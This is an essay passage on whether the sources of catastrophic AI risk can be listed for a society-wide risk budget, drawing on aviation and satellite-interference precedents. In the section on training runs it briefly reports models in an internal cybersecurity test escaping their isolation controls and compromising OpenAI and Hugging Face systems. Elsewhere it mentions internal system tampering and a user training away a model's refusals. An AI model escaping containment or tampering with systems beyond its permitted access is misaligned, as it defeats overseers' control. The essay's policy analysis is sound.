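# Whether the sources of catastrophic AI risk can be listed for a risk budget

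## Risk budgets and the things that would share them

A risk budget caps the total risk that an activity may create in a stated period and divides that total among the things that create it. The total may be a probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, or an expected amount of harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A hazard source is anything that can add to the total and could receive part of it, and the part it receives is its share. For advanced AI, the total would cover catastrophes such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that brings down critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. The sources would be AI models and the things people make from them.

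Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a catastrophe each year and knows of ten sources. An equal division gives each source a share of 1 in 100,000. If all ten stay within their shares, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is at most 10 × 1/100,000, which is 1/10,000. This holds however the sources are related, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. A regulator can therefore limit the total risk from these ten sources by checking each one separately. An unlisted eleventh source would add to that risk, and the total could pass the ceiling even if every listed source complied.

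Shares need not be equal. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work through security tasks in steps, proves that splitting a fixed error allowance equally gives the best guarantee. The proof assumes that each step's chance of error stays within its share whenever the earlier steps went right. With an allowance of 10% over two steps, equal shares guarantee success at least 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and shares of 9% and 1% guarantee 90.09%. This advantage almost disappears at the scale of catastrophic risk. For ten independent sources and a total of 1 in 10,000, giving the whole total to one source lowers the guaranteed chance of avoiding catastrophe by less than five in a billion compared with equal shares. Whoever divided a budget for AI could therefore give larger shares to the more useful sources and barely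 weaken the guarantee.

### One developer's budget and everyone's

Researchers on AI risk already use risk budgets at a small scale. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for tracking the risk of an AI system as it changes, calculates a system's total allowance by adding three caps, on the risk from its datasets, its hardware and its models. The organisation then estimates how much of the allowance each component is using at any moment. As with the steps of the security agent, the system's designers can list the components themselves because they decide what the components are.

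*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit use of a risk budget for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. It adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for the companies that build these models. A developer starts by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. When the tolerance is a number, the paper describes it as a budget that the developer may "spend" on developing different capabilities. A company that wants its models to write better code, for instance, might set aside more of the budget for the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. It would divide the budget based on expert advice, the expected benefit of each capability and its own priorities.

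Campos and colleagues then turn the tolerance into rules that staff can apply by pairing a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, with a measure of protection, such as the security around the model. In their invented example, a model that reaches 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench must have a stated level of security, so that the yearly chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million stays under 1%. Given a risk model of how harm comes about, any two of the tolerance, the danger threshold and the protection threshold determine the third. Campos and colleagues concede that such quantitative links are still hard to establish.

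That scheme divides the budget among the capabilities of a single developer. A society-wide budget would divide the total risk that society tolerates from AI among all sources, whoever made them. Campos and colleagues come close to this when they define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and when they argue that regulators should in principle set it through democratic processes. But in their account one developer uses the budget. The difference matters for one of their sample tolerances, which allows no more than a 10% chance per year that "an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that limit applies to each model separately, and five independent models just meet it, the chance that at least one of them enables such damage is 41% per year. If the limit applies to all models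 together, the five have to divide the 10%, which requires someone to know how many models there are.

Even within one company, a risk register may not capture the total risk. The register that Campos and colleagues recommend would record, for each risk, the level of the company's riskiest model, so a company with several similar models could be creating much more risk than is recorded. Their aviation comparison has a similar limit because it uses a rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so if airlines fly twice as much at the same rate, they can expect twice as many catastrophes. A society-wide budget would instead cap the total.

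Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, pointed out that under company policies a family of models might together exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk even though each model is below it. An adversary might combine several models that had each passed as safe, or automation might spread through many domains until its accumulated effect is catastrophic, though no single system is. The adversary case is hard for any risk budget to handle, because the harm comes from the combination and testing each model alone could miss it.

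Developers' public promises concern individual models and systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks "posed by a model or system" would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, quote that wording but expect the most likely slow-building harms to come from the cumulative effect of many AI systems in critical domains.

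### What developers have stated

A budget of either kind needs a total before anyone can divide it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the published safety frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. One criterion was whether the developer expresses its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. None does, and the highest score on that criterion was 10%.

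Several developers have described how severe the harms they want to prevent are, but none of them attached a probability. Under OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI set its line for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta described outcomes in words, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and hoped for progress in quantifying risks. OpenAI's definition is compatible with accepting either a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million yearly chance of thousands of deaths, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

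Developers use capability thresholds instead of a stated tolerance. These thresholds describe what a model would have to be able to do before stricter protections apply. The evaluation organisation METR found them in every policy it studied for the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They can imply a tolerance, as Raman and colleagues observe, but an outsider cannot derive a number from them.

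Stelling and colleagues judged only published documents, so a company may have a figure it has not disclosed. They also work at SaferAI, which produced the framework of Campos and colleagues, and they took their criteria from that framework. This choice of criteria probably explains some of the low overall scores (the median was 18%), but it matters much less for the missing probabilities, since a document either gives a probability or does not.

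The gap is understandable because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their risk, as the Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Developers can more easily estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, such as the world of a few years ago, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. But marginal risks measured against competitors do not add up to the total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 100 in a million when one company offers a dangerous capability and 105 in a million when two do. Each company can truthfully report that it adds only 5 in a million, given that the other already offers the capability. The two reported risks sum to 10 in a million, although the total risk to the public is 105 in a million.

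In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to address this problem. The original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic reasons that the overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also suggests that third parties should oversee all relevant frontier developers. Every three to six months, the company promises to publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and assesses each threat and the overall risk. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the company's board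 and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic (2026) describes its risk reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, which would be the closest yet to a sum over one developer's sources. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its headline claims in words rather than numbers. It rates expected harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) as "low" and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed "very unlikely". That month the company also raised one of its ratings from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Verbal grades can rank risks, and a change of grade is informative, but they cannot be summed to show how many "low" risks fill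 a budget or whether one company's "low" leaves room for another's.

OpenAI's statements in 2026 have a different emphasis. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes an ability, not the probability of a catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured arguments about risk before training runs continue, but admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those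 for aviation or nuclear power. In November, the company's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could apply across the industry, but they would cap capability, whereas a risk budget caps probability or expected harm.

No outside body fills the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how much risk is acceptable as an open question and finds no established way to validate, before release, the risks that developers decide to accept.

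### From a training run to a stranger's computer

If a government set a total risk budget, it would then need to know what to divide that budget among. An imagined model, Heron, illustrates the candidates.

When a company trains Heron, it produces a file of learned numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run Heron and alter it. Heron is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, and it can be a hazard source before any customer uses it. This has happened with real models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity test, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly describes separate safeguards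 for research, internal deployment and external release.

Heron's developer now fine-tunes it, training it a little further on medical texts. The developer also distills Heron by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate its answers. Both new models are derivatives. A derivative has its own weights and may differ from its parent in which requests it refuses or what it is good at.

To serve its customers, the developer runs the medical version in its own data centre and also places a copy of the weights with a cloud firm. The two copies are identical, but each site has different locks, staff and monitoring, so a thief or a malicious user may find one copy easier to reach.

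A software firm rents access to the medical version and writes a program around it, called a scaffold, that lets the model search patient records, keep notes, run code and call on other models over many steps. The scaffold doesn't change the weights, but Campos and colleagues point out that such additions can significantly alter what a model can do. A deployment is a model, with any scaffold, in use by a particular party for a particular purpose. A hospital that uses the finished product to draft treatment plans has one deployment. A chemical company that uses the same product to plan laboratory work has another, in which different things can go wrong.

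Meanwhile the developer has published the weights of the small imitation, which makes it an open-weight model. A stranger downloads a copy to a computer that the developer cannot see. The stranger trains away the model's refusals, which produces a derivative, and then creates another deployment by connecting the derivative to a scaffold found online and giving it a task. The stranger doesn't have to tell anyone about any of these steps.

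A regulator would not have to give each of these things its own share. The developer's share could cover all the copies it runs itself, and the hospital's could cover the whole product, including the scaffold. The regulator could even count the stranger's deployment against the share of the developer who published the weights, though that developer would then be responsible for a risk it can neither observe nor switch off. Any such arrangement needs rules about what counts as one source and who is responsible for it, and a way to find out what exists. Can anyone list frontier models, derivatives, copies, scaffolds and deployments completely enough for the shares to keep the total risk within the budget?

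## What makes a list of hazard sources closed

A closed list names every source that can add to the risk during the budget period. To divide a risk budget among the entries, a regulator needs a list that meets four requirements:

- The list names every source.
- It counts no source twice.
- It stays valid until the budget period ends.
- Each entry has someone whom the regulator can hold to its share.

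Suppose a country has a yearly risk budget of 1 in 10,000, and ten organisations each run one deployment of the imaginary model Heron and hold a share of 1 in 100,000. The regulator's list of hazard sources could fail any one of the four requirements while meeting the other three.

The regulator might have missed an eleventh organisation that has been running Heron all along. The ten entries on the list are accurate, distinct and stable, and each has an owner. But if the eleventh deployment carries as much risk as a full share allows, the total can reach 11 in 100,000, which is 10% over budget.

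Or there might be only nine deployments, one of which the regulator has listed twice, under the hospital that uses it and under the software firm that built it. The total stays within budget, since the ten shares still add up to 1 in 10,000, but the budget is badly divided. Either one share goes unused and the regulator turns away a tenth deployment for which there was room, or the hospital's product runs at twice the risk the regulator meant to allow. Double counting becomes dangerous when someone treats the length of the list as evidence that it is complete, because a duplicate can hide a missing source.

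A correct list can also become outdated during the year. If an eleventh organisation starts using Heron at midyear, at the same level of risk as the others, it adds about half a share by December and brings the total to 10.5 in 100,000. One of the ten organisations already listed might also change its deployment, for example by connecting Heron to laboratory equipment in July. It would still be on the list, but the regulator's assessment would no longer match how it uses Heron.

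Finally, the regulator may know about a source but be unable to control it. Suppose one of the ten deployments runs on rented computers under a false name, and the regulator estimates its risk at three shares. The list is complete, but the total is 12 in 100,000. The regulator can lower it only by reducing the shares of the nine organisations that complied.

### Four ways to arrive at a number of sources

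A regulator can get a list, or a number that stands in for one, in several ways that are easy to confuse.

People make a found list by searching for sources and writing down what they find. Every entry is real, but the length of the list depends on how hard they searched as well as on how many sources exist. Ten entries could mean that there are ten sources or that people stopped searching after ten.

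An assumed number of hazard sources is a figure, such as 100, that someone picks to divide the risk budget by, without listing or counting any sources. The figure may still be cautious, and may even turn out to be about right.

An estimated number comes from data and has a margin of error. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and similar methods might work for AI sources. If inspectors found 10 sources and a good estimate put the true number at 14, the regulator would know roughly how much of the budget to hold back for the other four, but not who was running them.

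A list of hazard sources is legally closed when the law forbids anything unlisted from operating. A register of licensed drivers is closed in this sense, because anyone missing from it may not drive. Some people drive without a licence anyway, so the register doesn't name everyone who might cause a crash. Legal closure helps because it obliges operators to register, but the regulator still has to catch those who don't.

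Mixing these up can make a budget look safer than it is. Suppose a regulator assumes 100 sources, gives each one a hundredth of the budget, and then finds 40. The remaining 60 shares are enough only if the undiscovered sources together need no more than that, and neither the assumption nor the search provides evidence that they do.

### Sources and ways of failing

A list of sources also differs from a list of the ways a source can cause harm. One deployment of Heron is a single source, but it might help someone make a pathogen, help someone break into a power grid, or escape its operator's control. Campos and colleagues divide a developer's budget among capabilities, so they are dividing it by ways of causing harm.

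Suppose these three are the only ways a Heron deployment can cause a catastrophe, and that together they give each deployment a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The regulator still needs to know how many deployments there are, because the total risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year with ten deployments and about 1 in 100 with a thousand. Conversely, a regulator that lists every deployment but overlooks one of the ways they can cause a catastrophe will underestimate the risk of each one, even though its list is closed.

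Aviation regulators have separate words for the causes of a dangerous situation and the situation itself. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aeroplanes, defines a failure mode as a specific way in which a part or system may fail, and a failure condition as the resulting state that affects the aeroplane or the people in or near it. Many failure modes can lead to the same failure condition. For example, a pilot flying through cloud could lose the main flight instruments because the power failed, a sensor broke or the software froze.

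Engineers can sometimes list the failure conditions even when they cannot list all the failure modes. The FAA accepts that it is impractical to analyze every part of a modern unit built from microcircuits. Engineers can instead assume that any failure of the unit produces the condition of concern. If they know how often the unit fails, that rate is a usable upper limit on how often the unit causes the condition. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for catastrophes caused by a frontier model.

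### How aviation came to divide by 100

The best-known risk budget with an assumed number of entries comes from aviation, where the entries are failure conditions. It began with Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to hazards in the design of the aeroplane's systems. They concluded that these hazards together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

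Checking a design against that total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, which the regulators found "onerous and somewhat impractical", in the FAA's words. They assumed instead that an aeroplane's systems could produce no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the total equally among these, which gave each condition a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

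The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same history in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a page of its certification rules and guidance, but says outright that the figure of about 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". EASA explains that nobody could tell whether a design met the total until they had analysed all of its systems together. With a fixed limit for each failure condition, the engineers who design the brakes can check their own work without waiting for results from the autopilot team.

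Even people who work on system safety can be unsure where the number came from. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, one participant vaguely remembered it as ten and didn't know whether anyone had written it down. Another pointed to *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that assumes as many as 100 catastrophic effects, and traced the figure to about three decades of experience after the Second World War. This origin is compatible with EASA's word "arbitrarily" if experience suggested a rough size and nobody actually counted.

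The aviation limit that Campos and colleagues offer as a model for AI, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, applies to each failure condition separately. Regulators derived it by dividing up a total limit a hundred times larger.

The FAA set limits for small aeroplanes in the same way, but with different numbers. Its *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) starts from the record of single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds, which in poor visibility had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of the total again came from the aeroplane's systems, so the target for all system failures was 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) per hour. The FAA assumed "from past service history" that about ten failure conditions could be catastrophic, so each received a limit of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) per hour. The reference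 to service history gives the ten slightly more support than the hundred, but the FAA still presents it as an assumption.

The guidance for small aeroplanes also covers the case where the assumption is wrong. An aeroplane with considerably more than ten catastrophic failure conditions, along with higher performance and many complex systems, may need a lower limit for each condition, because thirty conditions at 1 in a million per hour each could add up to 3 in 100,000 per hour, three times the target. The FAA sorts small aeroplanes into four classes, and the limit for catastrophic conditions falls by a factor of ten from one class to the next. For an aeroplane between two classes, the FAA suggests using the lower of the two limits rather than calculating a new one from the exact number of conditions.

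Someone has to look for catastrophic failure conditions to know that an aeroplane has more than ten. The FAA makes whoever applies for approval, such as the manufacturer, responsible for identifying and classifying each failure condition, and expects the applicant to get the certifying authority's agreement early. Aviation therefore uses an assumed number of conditions to set the size of each share, then gives a share to each condition the engineers find. If they find 60 catastrophic conditions in a large aeroplane, the shares add up to 6 in 100 million per hour, within the total of 10 in 100 million. If they find 150, the shares exceed the total by half.

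### Why an assumed number was good enough

The engineers search a single, bounded design. The manufacturer decides what goes into the aeroplane, and a typical safety analysis lists the parts and equipment in each system. The FAA would like catastrophic failure conditions never to occur on any large aeroplane, but in practice it judges each application for a type certificate (the approval of a design) separately. The limits are rates per flight hour, so applying them doesn't require counting the world's aeroplanes.

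The certifying authority sees the manufacturer's analysis before approving the design. If the manufacturer forgets a failure condition, officials who have examined other aeroplanes may notice the omission, and they can withhold the certificate.

Regulators also control changes to a design after it is certified. For any modification to a certified aeroplane, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still applies or a plan for a new one. If another firm modifies the aeroplane and the manufacturer won't share its data, that firm may have to produce its own analysis of the parts it changed and the parts they affect. This keeps the list of failure conditions up to date and makes someone responsible for each change.

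Above all, aeroplanes fly enough for people to discover bad assumptions from experience. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and met the Concorde target would have about five severe accidents a year from its systems. If the true rate were ten times higher, investigators would notice. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aeroplanes built to them, with sound design and engineering judgement, have remained acceptably safe in service. Experience would not correct a budget for catastrophic AI risk in this way. If the budget were 1 in 10,000 a year and the true risk were ten times higher, a catastrophe would still happen only about once in a thousand years.

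The FAA relies on these numbers less than their precision suggests. It states that they are not "accident-rate goals or expectations" and are only for evaluating hazards that engineers can control statistically. It may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for a catastrophic condition, so the probabilities of 100 accepted conditions could add up to three times the original total. But a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

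Much of the protection comes from fail-safe design. Engineers must assume that any single part or connection will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. They add backups, keep systems apart so that one failure doesn't cause another, and leave safety margins for unforeseen conditions. The Concorde standard relied on this principle so heavily that it originally set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic conditions, only for all of them together. Even under the later one-in-a-billion limit, a manufacturer can't excuse a dangerous single failure by calculating that it is rare. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that it will never occur.

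Fail-safe design makes an incomplete list less dangerous. If a fault that nobody listed stops one engine, a second can keep the aeroplane flying, unless the same fault stops it too. The regulators who assumed 100 failure conditions were therefore not relying on that number alone to protect passengers from the conditions they had missed. An AI risk budget that used the number without an equivalent of the second engine would leave out the stronger of the two protections.

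Aviation also keeps its list manageable by leaving some things out. Engineers have to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. The FAA also exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability limits, because evacuations can unfold in too many ways to estimate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A risk budget for AI catastrophes could also use such requirements where probabilities can't be estimated. But it would have to include intentional acts, because one of the catastrophes it is meant to prevent is a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help.

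### Closing a list by choosing categories

Another way to close a list of AI risk sources is to choose broad categories in advance. *CENTRY*, by Bonny Banerjee and Geetha Raju, does this with its caps on datasets, hardware and models. It treats the system's risk as roughly the sum of these three parts, but does not claim that the parts are independent or that an observer could always tell from the system's behaviour which of them caused a problem. If a dataset and a model are dangerous only in combination, the organisation's rating procedure assigns the joint risk to the categories. This convention avoids double counting without requiring anyone to discover where the risk came from.

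The categories have to be read broadly to cover what happens in practice. In an invented example from Banerjee and Raju, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines gives a confident answer without citing a source while a retrieval source of doubtful origin is active. *CENTRY* puts the probability of elevated dataset risk at 97.7%, above the 30% threshold for that category, and restricts which sources the assistant can use. This counts material the assistant looks up while working as part of the datasets, but another organisation could reasonably count it as part of the scaffold, for which *CENTRY* has no category.

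Banerjee and Raju call the three-part division a "deliberately restricted first approximation", and they have not yet tested the method experimentally. The division has no separate categories for the circumstances of deployment, human oversight, outside tools or interactions among several AI systems, though an organisation could add them. These omissions would matter a great deal to a society-wide budget, because the same model can carry very different risks in a hospital and in a chemical company.

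Broad categories suit a single organisation because it controls everything inside them. *CENTRY* assumes that someone can observe the system's interactions with the outside world and restrict or change its data, hardware or models when a rating gets too high. The organisation doesn't need to know the source of every problem in advance, as long as it can act on the category where the problem appears.

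A government could divide its budget in the same way among models, derivatives, copies, scaffolds and deployments. Adding a category called "everything else" would make the list cover every source, but no one would be responsible for keeping that category within its share of the budget. The category would include, for example, someone who downloads a copy of a model and alters it at home.

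## Why fixed shares fail when sources are added

Someone who alters a downloaded model at home has no share of the risk budget, so the regulator has set no limit on the risk this person adds. The same problem affects any budget that combines fixed shares with an open list, meaning a list that may omit sources or gain new ones during the budget period. The argument has three premises:

1. Compliance with the shares guarantees the total only if every contributing source holds a share and the shares add up to no more than the budget.
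2. A regulator that fixes shares in advance bases them on the list of sources as it stands at the time.
3. Some AI sources will be missing from that list or will appear after the regulator has set the shares.

It follows that compliance with fixed shares does not guarantee that the risk from AI stays within the budget.

The first premise follows from addition. If every listed source stays within its share, the total risk is at most S + U, where S is the sum of the shares and U is the risk from unlisted sources. A regulator that has given out the whole budget has left no room for unlisted risk. If it has given out 80%, the total is guaranteed to stay within the budget only if U is at most 20% of the budget, and the regulator can't determine that by checking the listed sources.

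Fixed shares satisfy the second premise by definition. The claim that some sources will be missing is a factual one, and it is more plausible for derivative models, which a stranger can make on a home computer, than for frontier models, which a company needs a large data centre to train. One missing source is enough for the argument to hold, because no share limits it and it could carry more risk than all the listed sources together.

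An added source can break the guarantee without pushing the total risk over the budget. Suppose the ten organisations that run Heron each use only half of their share, which is 1 in 100,000 a year. If an eleventh appears with a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total is 6 in 100,000, within the budget of 10 in 100,000. But the budget held because the ten organisations happened to be safer than the rules required, and a regulator that checks only whether each one is under its limit would not know this. To find out, it would have to estimate how much risk each organisation creates and how much the unlisted ones add, which is work that fixed shares seemed to make unnecessary.

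### How the permitted total grows

A regulator might instead find every new source and give it the same share as the existing ones. Many safety rules work this way, setting one standard limit for every applicant. Every source is then listed, but the shares add up to more than the budget.

Let B be the budget and N₀ the number of sources the regulator expected. Each source gets a share of B/N₀. If there are actually N sources and each uses its whole share, together they use B × N/N₀. Twice as many sources as expected may therefore create twice the intended risk, whatever the size of the budget.

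Suppose the budget is 1 in 10,000 a year and the regulator divides it equally among 30 frontier models, so each may carry a risk of 1 in 300,000 a year. If the number of models grows to 165 and the shares stay fixed, the permitted total is 5.5 times the budget.

| Number of sources | Permitted total with fixed shares | Share that would keep the total at 1 in 10,000 | Average use of the fixed shares at which the budget is just met |
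|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 100% |
| 60 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 3.3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 30% |
| 165 | 5.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.65 million | 18% |

The last column shows how much the budget relies on operators staying below their limits as sources are added. With 165 sources, the total stays within the budget only if the average source uses no more than 18% of what it is allowed.

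As before, the permitted total is an upper limit on the probability that at least one source causes a catastrophe. If the 165 sources are independent, that probability is about 5.498 in 10,000, just below the limit of 5.5. If the sources can only fail all together, in the same year, because of a single shared flaw, it is only 1 in 300,000, the same as for one source. That year could be far more harmful than a year with one failure, though, and a budget for expected harm would include that extra harm. Expected losses add up exactly, however the sources are related, as long as the regulator attributes each loss to only one source.

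The permitted total also depends on when sources are added. If their number rises steadily from 30 to 165 over a year, it averages 97.5, and the permitted total for that year is 3.25 times the budget. From the next year on, the total is 5.5 times the budget.

The regulator could keep the total at 1 in 10,000 by recalculating the shares, but every share would then fall by 82%. A developer whose model met the old limit could breach the new one only because other companies had released models. If it had been using its whole share, it would have to make its model 5.5 times safer or withdraw it. A developer that had published the weights could do neither for other people's copies.

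### Sources that look too small to list

If a regulator lists only the large sources and ignores the tiny ones, the risk it leaves out could exceed the whole budget. A source with a 1 in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰) chance of causing a catastrophe each year uses a millionth of a budget of 1 in 10,000, so inspecting it would be hard to justify. But if derivatives brought the number of such sources to 1.86 million, their combined risk would be 1.86 in 10,000, which is 86% over the budget without counting any frontier models. Their average risk would have to fall to about 1 in 18.6 billion just to fit within the budget, and that would leave nothing for other sources.

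The reply would still be right if, for example, the average risk were 1 in a trillion. The same 1.86 million sources would then use less than 2% of the budget, and the regulator could reasonably leave them alone. The total risk from small sources is their number multiplied by their average risk, so the regulator needs an upper limit on both.

The average is probably harder to establish, because a few dangerous sources can determine it. Suppose that all but 186 of the 1.86 million sources are harmless, and that each of the 186 has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The average is again 1 in 10 billion and the total 1.86 in 10,000. An inspector who tested 1,000 sources at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous ones, and might conclude that the whole group was safe to ignore.

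### Satellite interference and the assumed 3.5 systems

Satellite regulators have had to deal with this kind of growth. Like aviation regulators, they divided a total, in this case a limit on radio interference, by an assumed number of sources. But their sources were separate systems that belonged to different operators and countries.

A geostationary satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation above the equator, so a dish on the ground can stay pointed at one spot in the sky. Satellites in lower orbits, such as SpaceX's Starlink broadband satellites, move across the sky. Many use the same frequencies as geostationary satellites and can interfere with the dish's reception when they pass near its line of sight.

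In 2000 the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, agreed on aggregate limits for the interference that all lower-orbit systems together may cause to geostationary services, and single-entry limits for the interference from each system. According to ITU's *Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023), the members derived the main single-entry limits from the aggregate ones by assuming "a maximum effective number" of 3.5 systems.

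*Resolution 770 After WRC-23*, a technical note from Transfinite, a company that sells software for these calculations, describes the steps. Engineers modelled how often rain and noise make typical geostationary links fail. They then calculated how much more often the links would fail with the interference that various proposed aggregate limits would allow. Finally, they converted the aggregate limits that passed this test into limits for a single system.

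Sources differ on how strict the test was. A paper by seven Pacific island states in the ITU's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2023) puts the allowance for all systems at 10% of the time a link is unavailable, while Transfinite gives 3%. The smaller figure may be the allowance for one system, since 10% divided by 3.5 is just under 3%. In a simplified example where a link may be unavailable for ten hours a year, the 10% rule allows all lower-orbit systems together to account for one of those hours, and dividing by 3.5 gives each system about 17 minutes.

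The number is not a whole number because systems have different orbits and do not interfere equally. The ITU warns that total interference will not be directly related to how many systems share a frequency band, and it expected few systems to share one. If ten systems each produced as much interference as its individual limit allows, and all of it added up, the total would be nearly 2.9 times the aggregate limit.

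The ITU also accepts that the total could exceed the aggregate limit. Its members have agreed to meet regularly, for example once a year, to calculate the total and reduce it if necessary. But they will not hold the substantive meetings until the ITU adopts a suitable method for the calculation. In 2023 it asked its experts to develop one, preferably before July 30, 2027. Operators have had individual limits derived from an aggregate limit for more than 25 years, but there is still no agreed procedure for enforcing the aggregate limit.

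The satellite industry changed greatly over the same period. According to the Pacific states' ITU paper, none of the systems that the designers of the limits had in mind ever began operating. In *Trends in non-planned satellite filings*, a presentation from the ITU's radio bureau, Kadyrov (2023) reported applications for systems of tens of thousands of satellites, and in one case more than 485,000. Kadyrov warned that the software for checking the limits might not run on extreme cases.

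This growth doesn't show that interference has passed the aggregate limit. Many applications describe satellites that nobody has launched. The single-entry limit also applies to a whole system instead of each satellite, so an operator that adds satellites must fit them all under the same limit. This makes the total much less sensitive to growth, but it also creates a way around the limit. One system can use several applications, and the ITU checks each one separately, so an operator could in effect receive more than one share. An AI developer could do the same by registering variants of one model as separate sources.

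On April 30, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite services, voted to replace the old limits on transmissions from lower-orbit satellites in three frequency ranges. Most of the new rules took effect in July. The FCC argued in *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) that the old limits relied on theoretical designs from the 1990s and forced operators to protect geostationary services far more than those services needed. It expects the change to let the same number of satellites carry two to eight times as much traffic, and estimates the economic benefits at well over $2 billion. The international limits still protect neighbouring countries that have not agreed to more interference.

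Under the new rules, operators are supposed to negotiate first. If they reach no agreement, each lower-orbit system may reduce the average data rate of a geostationary link by at most 3% and add at most 0.1 percentage points, or just under nine hours a year, to the time the link is unavailable. Other rules cover links that cannot adjust their data rate, and still others keep satellites from transmitting too close to a dish's line of sight.

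The FCC declined to set any aggregate limit. It found no technical basis for one in the evidence it had received, and noted that supporters of a limit had submitted no studies of combined interference. It also worried that a limit would keep out new competitors because of interference that might never arise. The US rules for these transmissions therefore no longer assume 3.5 systems, or any other number, and a tenth system gets the same limit as the first. If ten systems each used their full allowance of about nine hours, all at different times, a geostationary customer could lose almost 88 hours of service a year.

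The FCC expects the combined effect to be smaller than this kind of multiplication suggests, and it may reconsider an aggregate limit if a need for one becomes clear. Waiting is reasonable for interference because customers notice it and operators can reduce it. A regulator that took the same approach to AI risk might not learn that the risk had exceeded its budget until a catastrophe happened.

### Falling satellites

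Regulators limit the risk from each satellite that falls back to Earth, but they set no limit on the total risk from all of them. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that, for each object that re-enters the atmosphere, the chance of debris injuring or killing someone on the ground should be below 1 in 10,000. The FCC applies the same limit to each commercial satellite it regulates.

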